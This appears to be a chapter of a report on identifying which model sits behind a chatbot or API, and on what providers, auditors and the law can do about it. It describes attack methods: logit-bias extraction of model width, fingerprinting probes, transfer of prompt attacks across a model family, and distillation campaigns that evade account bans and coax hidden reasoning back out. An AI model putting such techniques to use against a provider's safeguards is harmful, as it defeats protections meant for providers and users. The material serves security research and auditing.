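Fraud investigators often have only a chatbot's messages. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had a small language model hold ordinary conversations with chatbots, since a scammer might notice unusual probes. Given a few turns of conversation, a classifier identified the chatbot's base model from six candidates with 98% accuracy.

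Investigators may be more interested in whether two scam messages come from the same operation. White and colleagues approached this by training a second classifier to judge whether two chatbots had the same model and system prompt. They tested it on prompts that were not in its training data:

| Conversations per chatbot | AUC |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 0.94 |

With one conversation per chatbot, the classifier could detect 37% of matches while wrongly matching 9.5% of unrelated pairs. With 50, it could detect 76% while wrongly matching 7.3%. Suppose an investigator compares a new scam chatbot with 1,000 earlier ones, ten of which have the same model and prompt. With one conversation each, the classifier would find about four of the ten and wrongly flag about 94 others. With 50 each, it would find about eight and wrongly flag about 72. The results can help an investigator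 decide where to look first, but a match is far from proof that two chatbots share a model and prompt.

White and colleagues also tested the method on conversations between suspected scammers and a simulated victim on Bluesky, Truth Social and WhatsApp. The AUC was 0.96 for a single pair of conversations, but fell to 0.81 after they removed messages the scammers had reused. This test matched conversations from the same account, so it doesn't show how well the method links different accounts run by one gang. The researchers couldn't check the 98% figure on real scams, because nobody outside the operations knew which models the scammers used.

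A scammer could have another model rephrase every reply. In a controlled test, rephrasing lowered the AUC by 0.10, but comparing ten pairs of conversations raised it back to 0.94.

### Why buyers ask where a model came from

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of open models from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party warn that companies can adapt such a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

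US lawmakers examined three companies: Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's developer, Anysphere. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models help Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model could take six months. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

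The committees learned this from company documents and briefings, which most buyers can't demand. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists an "AI bill of materials" among the report's 12 recommendations. If the bill of materials named the models in each product, buyers could check it with token counts and identification probes.

Security flaws are another reason to ask about a model's origin. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced one model with a known flaw to 449 software repositories and 24 derived models. Security warnings usually stay with the original model, so a company using a renamed derivative might never see them. Watermarks may not reveal the origin either, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that compression or further training can make them undetectable.

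Knowing a model's origin doesn't settle whether it is safe. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cautions that tracing a model's descent does not show that it behaves well, and that odd output alone does not prove malicious intent. Even the House committees accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

### What the knowledge adds

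An attacker can often succeed without knowing the model family. Dziemian and colleagues ran a competition that hid the models' names from attackers, who still successfully attacked all 13. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% of attempts succeeded. Real attackers would usually have a harder time, because the competitors could see the whole conversation before writing their attacks.

Knowing the model's family can still reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. When the organisers tried the collected attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, 2.5% worked. The success rate was above 10% for attacks that had worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from the same family, and 1% to 5% for those that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4. At those rates, an attacker would need about 40 tries on average with the full collection and fewer than ten with the attacks that had worked on Sonnet 4.5. The difference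 hardly matters to someone who can make hundreds of attempts unnoticed, but it could be decisive if the provider blocks an account after a few failures.

Repeated testing can show a buyer many bad answers, but it is unlikely to reveal a licence restriction or a flaw in a model file. A buyer who knows which model a product contains can look up its licence and known flaws, and ask the supplier whether it has fixed those flaws. Identifying the model therefore seems more valuable to a buyer with no other way to inspect the system than to an attacker who can keep trying. Getting the model family wrong also harms the buyer more, because the buyer may ignore a warning that applies to their product, while an attacker wastes some attempts.

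## How can providers limit what outsiders infer?

Providers can return less information, disguise their answers, limit queries or look for suspicious users. Most of these measures slow outsiders down without stopping them, and all of them have some drawback for ordinary customers.

PromptRiskDB's *Discover AI Model Ontology*, a third-party copy of a MITRE ATLAS entry, links two defences to the discovery of a system's categories. MITRE now calls them Predictive AI Output Obfuscation (AML.M0002) and Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate (AML.M0004). Output obfuscation means withholding or blurring details the application doesn't need, such as scores, rankings, labels and metadata. Query limits cap how many requests each user, key or device can send, in short bursts and over longer periods.

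### Returning less

PromptRiskDB suggests returning fewer results and making the categories less specific. If an image service merges "husky" and "wolf" into "canine" and returns no finer scores, no number of queries will recover the distinction from its labels, a guarantee few other measures offer. But customers lose the distinction too, and some may need it.

Rounding scores costs customers less, but it also protects less. Take the lender whose weights of 2 for income and −1 for debt an outsider recovered from three exact scores. If the lender rounds its scores to one decimal, the same three queries give this:

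| Input (income, debt) | Exact score | Rounded score | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ from the rounded score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.269 | 0.3 | −0.85 |
| (1, 0) | 0.731 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| (0, 1) | 0.119 | 0.1 | −2.20 |

The weights are now about 1.7 and −1.35. The copy gives debt too much influence, so it makes some wrong decisions. For example, an applicant with income 0.9 and debt 0.6 has a true score of 0.55 and gets a loan, but the copy would decline them.

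An outsider can still recover the weights from rounded scores by sending more queries, because the displayed score changes from 0.4 to 0.5 exactly where the true score is 0.45. With debt at 0, the outsider can find this change at an income of about 0.400 with ten queries that keep halving the range. Ten more locate the change from 0.6 to 0.7, where the true score is 0.65, at an income of about 0.810. For a true score $p$, $\ln(p/(1-p))$ rises by 0.82 between these two points, so the weight on income is 0.82/0.41, or 2. A third search, with income at 1 and debt varying, gives the weight on debt. Rounding therefore raises the number of queries needed from three to about 30.

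Hiding the confidence scores altogether further raises the number of queries needed to copy a model. The increase was 50-fold in experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, but a copy would still have cost only about 20 cents at Amazon's 2016 price.

A provider can also add random noise to its scores. If the noise is different each time, an outsider can repeat a query and average the scores, though cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many queries. If the provider always adds the same noise to the same input, the outsider has to average over slightly different inputs instead. The noise also makes the scores less accurate for customers who rely on precise ones.

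### What OpenAI and Google changed

The best-documented change to a commercial interface followed a 2024 attack in which Carlini and colleagues found the widths of five OpenAI models. The attack depended on combining log probabilities with logit bias, a feature that let users raise or lower a token's logit.

According to their timeline, Carlini and colleagues notified the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its interface after the standard 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both limited the use of logit bias together with log probabilities. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* noticed that a bias still influenced which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log probabilities. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

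The change made the attack take more queries but did not prevent it. Without using log probabilities, an outsider can raise a token's bias until that token replaces the model's first choice. The bias needed equals the gap between the two tokens' logits. The best version of this method took Carlini and colleagues 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the original attack.

They also showed that outsiders can infer hidden probabilities from a very limited interface. Suppose it returns only the top token's log probability, and users can only lower a token's logit by 1. The top token has a probability of 0.50 and another token has 0.20. Lowering the second token's logit by 1 divides its weight by $e$, from 0.20 to 0.074. The weights now add up to 0.874 instead of 1, so the top token's probability rises to 0.50/0.874, or 0.572. From this rise, the outsider can calculate that the second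 token's original probability was 0.20. In practice, the method was much less precise than the original attack.

Removing logit bias would prevent this method from working, but developers use it to control a model's wording and keep its output in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing it with a list of tokens the model must not produce. The provider would also have to calculate the returned log probabilities without applying the list, since blocking a token raises the probabilities of all the others, just as lowering its logit does.

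A provider can also change the model itself by adding dummy dimensions to the final layer, which made GPT-2 Small look as if its width were 1,024 instead of 768. This takes few resources but hides little besides the width. A more thorough redesign would split the final layer into two parts with a non-linear step between them, but the second part would need more than 10 billion parameters for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

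Even 20 log probabilities from a single API call can unintentionally reveal which number format a model uses for its logits, as Zhang, Rando and colleagues showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*. Formats differ in which numbers they can represent. In the 16-bit BF16 format, for example, numbers between 16 and 32 can only be multiples of an eighth. Log probabilities are logits shifted by a common constant, so the researchers searched for a shift that turned all 20 values into numbers a given format allows. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16.

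Many newer models return no log probabilities. The forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an OpenAI error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. However, a developer in another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get them from both models with reasoning switched off, but not when also asking for output in a fixed structure. Security may not be the reason for these limits, since OpenAI's *Create chat completion* says only that support for parameters can differ between models. The limits also affect honest customers, such as the developer in the second thread, who wanted log probabilities to measure the model's confidence in its classifications.

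### Cleaning the metadata

Cursor could have prevented the discovery of Composer 2's base model by that route if it had replaced "kimi-k2p5" with a random string, which would have taken almost no effort. Ideally, the string would change whenever the model does, so that customers could still detect updates without learning the model's origin.

Token counts are harder to disguise because customers pay by the token. A provider could count all text with one published tokenizer, whichever model answers, or charge by the character. Either would stop outsiders from using the bill to compare tokenizers. But the charge would no longer match the provider's own costs, and customers couldn't tell exactly how much text would fit in the context window.

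Rounding token counts has the same weakness as rounding scores. If a provider rounds up to the next 50, an outsider can test how many short words must be added to a message before the count jumps. Halving the range with each query finds that number in about six queries, which gives the exact count if each added word is one token. Many APIs also let users limit an answer's length in tokens. An outsider can set a limit of 20 and see where the text breaks off, which reveals something about the tokenizer even without a bill.

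Timing is harder still. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* tested which traffic patterns an eavesdropper needs to recognise one of ten models from an encrypted connection:

| Patterns available to the classifier | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| All | 95.7% |
| All except timing | 95.7% |
| All except packet size | 95.8% |
| All except bursts | 86.3% |

A burst is a run of packets in the same direction. Its size and duration overlap with the other patterns, so hiding only the timing or only the packet sizes would probably achieve very little. The experiment removed patterns from the classifier's data and did not test a working defence, which might change several patterns at once.

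A provider could send packets of equal size at equal intervals, but every model would have to send at the pace of the slowest. The typical gap between packets ranged from about 19 to 52 milliseconds across the ten models, so a 500-packet answer from the fastest model would take 26 seconds instead of 9.5. Sending each answer in one piece would remove most of the pattern, and total response volume identified the right model only 23% of the time. But users would have to wait for the whole answer before reading any of it.

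Padding also helps hide what users are doing. From the response traffic alone, the same researchers could tell which of six kinds of task a user had set 67% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A provider may therefore have good reason to pad its traffic even if it doesn't mind people knowing which model it uses.

Prompt caching needs its own safeguards. Giving each customer a separate cache protects their prompts from other customers, but outsiders can still test the architecture with prompts of their own. To prevent that, the provider would have to delay cached responses until they took as long as uncached ones. The provider would still save computing, but customers would lose the faster responses.

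### Disguising the answers

Adding instructions to the system prompt is the easiest way to change how a model writes, but it does little to hide which model is in use. LLMmap identifies models with about 95% accuracy across a variety of hidden prompts.

Filtering out the probes works better against known methods. *AdaptPrint* ran the questions from four identification methods through a filter that blocks anything outside a service's subject. The counts cover each question at each service:

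| Method | Questions the filter flagged as off-topic |
| --- | --- |
| LLMmap | 133 of 144 |
| Model equality testing | 399 of 450 |
| ZeroPrint | 112 of 180 |
| *AdaptPrint* | 3 of 54 |

Nearly all of AdaptPrint's tailored questions got through a strict filter, at an average cost of about four cents per target. Such a filter therefore stops people who use a published list of probes, but not people who adapt them. It may also refuse a customer who asks an innocent, slightly off-topic question.

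Further training doesn't reliably hide a model. *AdaptPrint* tested two retrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B at six settings each and ranked the original model first in 8 of the 12 cases. Routing requests among several models might do more, but *AdaptPrint* did not test this. However, each round of its probing uses only two consecutive questions on the same topic, and a router that sorts by topic would probably send both to the same model.

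The most thorough way to hide a model's identity is to have a second model reword every answer. Kurian, Holland and Oesch (2025) tested this on nine small open models in *Attacks and Defenses Against LLM Fingerprinting*. Rewording cut LLMmap's accuracy in identifying them from 90–100% to 5–45%, depending on the model. Average accuracy ranged from 24.4% to 47.4% across seven versions of the second model's instructions.

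The best version kept an average cosine similarity of 0.956 between the original and reworded answers. Cosine similarity compares numerical representations of two texts, and a score of 1 means they point in the same direction. It is a weak test of quality because two sentences can score high and still disagree on a crucial point, such as whether a drug is safe for children. Kurian and colleagues did not check whether the reworded answers were still correct.

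The results probably also overstate the protection, because LLMmap had not been trained on reworded text, and a determined outsider could train a classifier on it. Comparing more answers could also help the outsider, as it did when White and colleagues tested rephrased chatbot messages. Rewording requires the provider to pay for a second model, makes users wait longer for each answer, and could break computer code.

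These disguises can hide a model's identity, but they don't hide its decision rule or make its biases harder to measure. An auditor can still count rejections by group, however the rejections are worded, and can still detect that a shopping agent prefers products in the top row, however it phrases its recommendations.

### Limiting queries

A cap on queries works best against methods that need many of them. Suppose a system has 100 equally likely labels, returns one per query and allows each account 100 queries. On average, one account would find about 63 of the labels, but six accounts that pool their results would miss fewer than one.

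MITRE warns that users may evade request limits by spreading requests, changing accounts or using stolen credentials, and that limits may not stop attacks that need few requests. Identifying a model often takes so few requests that no useful service could set a limit low enough to prevent it. Kurian and colleagues trained a program to choose the best probes from a list of 50. Three of its chosen probes identified the correct model out of nine 93.9% of the time, compared with 82.2% for three random probes.

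Carlini and colleagues considered a narrower limit, on how many times users can apply logit bias to the same prompt. The limit would have to be unrelated to the model's true width, or it would reveal that width. The provider would also have to combine the records of all its users, since one person can open many accounts. Keeping such records is a privacy risk for other users.

### Watching for suspicious queries

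A provider can look for users who seem to be studying or copying its model, rather than limit everyone. PRADA, an early detector that Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, measures how far each new query is from the same user's earlier ones. These distances tend to follow a bell curve for ordinary queries, but an attacker who creates queries by altering earlier ones produces a different pattern. Carlini and colleagues note that attackers can often evade detectors of this kind, for example by adding harmless queries to restore the expected pattern.

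The largest known cases involve distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

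In September, Anthropic reported larger campaigns:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

These counts come from Anthropic, which used the February report to argue for export controls on chips, and outsiders can't check them. The increase may also be partly due to better detection. But per-account limits would have failed to stop the copying even if the true figures were half as large.

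Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. With a limit of 100 a day per account, it would have needed about 30,000 accounts to keep that pace, and a single proxy network in the February report already had more than 20,000. The same limit would also have stopped honest developers whose software sends thousands of requests a day.

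Banning individual accounts doesn't keep outsiders out, because they can switch to others. Anthropic describes "hydra cluster" networks, in which a new account replaces each one that it bans. It also says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

The provider therefore has to link accounts to each other. In DeepSeek's case, Anthropic found shared payment methods, identical patterns and coordinated timing. It also looks for prompts that seem harmless individually but arrive tens of thousands of times, with small variations, from hundreds of accounts. Proxy networks make this harder by mixing such prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

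Any detector will also flag some honest users. Suppose a service has 10 million honest accounts and 5,000 fraudulent ones, and its detector catches 99% of the fraudulent ones but wrongly flags 0.1% of the honest ones. It would flag 4,950 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones. Requiring flagged users to verify their identity, as Anthropic sometimes does, is less harmful than banning them immediately, but it takes away their anonymity.

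Detectors are especially likely to flag bias auditors. A paired test sends many near-duplicate prompts on one narrow subject, a pattern Anthropic describes as a hallmark of distillation. An attacker preparing to exploit a known weakness can identify the model with only eight questions, so detectors may catch a careful auditor more easily than the attacker.

### Making copies less useful

A provider can also make its model's responses less useful to anyone trying to copy it. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, because the full reasoning is especially useful for training another model. It also returns an encrypted reference that lets it continue from its earlier reasoning in the next message.

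Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek got around this by saving the reference, opening a new session and asking Claude to turn it back into the full text. Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the reasoning. Most failed, but it used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Fable 5.1 added another safeguard that stops new API accounts from changing the messages that came before the reasoning.

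Stronger protection of one model can also lead attackers to target others. Zhipu first tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's Fable model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up because of Fable's safeguards, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

Customers and auditors also lose access to the full reasoning. This matters less for a bias test, which depends on decisions, than for finding out why an agent made a particular mistake.

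### What the law allows providers to forbid

Many providers try to prevent probing by contract. OpenAI's terms of use, for example, forbid customers from reverse engineering its models or using their output to develop competing ones. How much probing such a clause covers is unclear. Reverse engineering probably includes extracting a model's weights but not measuring how often a system rejects women. Identifying the base model is harder to classify.

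Trade secret law gives providers limited help. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, reverse engineering is not in itself an improper way to learn a secret. The EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive similarly allows people to study and test a product that is publicly available or lawfully in their possession, unless a valid duty, such as one set by contract, restricts them. How much trade secret law protects a provider therefore depends heavily on its terms of service.

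Breaking a provider's terms of service is not usually a crime in itself in the United States. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers wanted to create fictitious profiles on job websites to test for discrimination. A federal court in Washington, D.C., concluded that violating the sites' terms in this way would not break the main US computer crime law. A provider can still sue for breach of contract or close the account, and losing the account would end most audits.

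In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would provide legal protection by promising not to sue these researchers, and technical protection by not suspending their accounts for their research. Independent organisations could help decide who qualifies, to keep companies from choosing only friendly researchers.

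Attackers can pose as researchers. Anthropic says people most often set up fraudulent accounts through security research programmes, educational accounts and start-up organisations, and it has tightened its checks on all three. Some checking is necessary, but a slow or unpredictable process would discourage independent researchers more than a well-funded laboratory that can buy access through a proxy.

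### When a provider has to explain

The law sometimes requires providers to reveal part of what they would prefer to hide. One example is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, relied on trade secrecy to avoid explaining it fully.

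The court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have changed the result.

That is close to a counterfactual explanation, and one of those revealed the two-feature lender's whole boundary. Real credit models have many more features, and each customer receives an explanation only of their own case, so copying such a model this way would require many customers to share their explanations. The risk seems modest compared with that of an API that answers unlimited questions.

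Trade secrets still have some protection. If a company believes an explanation would expose one, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

The ruling concerns people about whom a company has made an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. It doesn't give anyone a right to probe a system, so an auditor couldn't rely on it to submit 1,000 invented applicants. It also doesn't address whether a company must name the base model behind a chatbot.

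### Attackers, auditors and selective access

Providers have a reasonable case for secrecy. Attackers can use a system's scores to find inputs that get past a filter, and competitors can use its answers to train a rival model. An auditor who publishes a detailed method also makes it available to people who would misuse it.

Auditors can object that these measures also hide misconduct. If every provider on OpenRouter had used uniform token counts, Parikh would have lost some of the strongest evidence that an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was running Gemma. A neutral identifier would have kept Cursor's customers from learning about Kimi so soon. Without log probabilities, many audits would need far more queries.

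Restrictions that apply equally to everyone can also hinder auditors more than the attackers they are meant to stop. For example, a laboratory willing to use stolen credit cards can get around an account limit, but a university researcher usually can't.

MITRE recommends limiting the public release of technical information about a product. It also recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists everything that went into building a system so that people can respond quickly when someone finds a flaw. These recommendations can conflict, but a provider can follow both by giving the list to its customers and auditors without publishing it.

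With selective access, the public might get labels and rounded scores, while approved auditors get exact scores, log probabilities, true token counts and higher query limits. Similarly, under the EU court's solution, a company may have to show its secret to an authority without showing it to everyone. I think providers should share the base model's name and version more widely, at least with paying customers, because customers need this information to check for known flaws and attackers can often find it out anyway.

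Selective access has two serious weaknesses. If the provider decides who qualifies, it can exclude its critics, so an independent body should have a say. The provider also knows which accounts belong to auditors and can give them better answers than everyone else. Unless a service offers hardware attestation, auditors still need to send some queries through ordinary accounts and compare the answers. A safe harbour that covered only registered accounts would not protect them when they did this.
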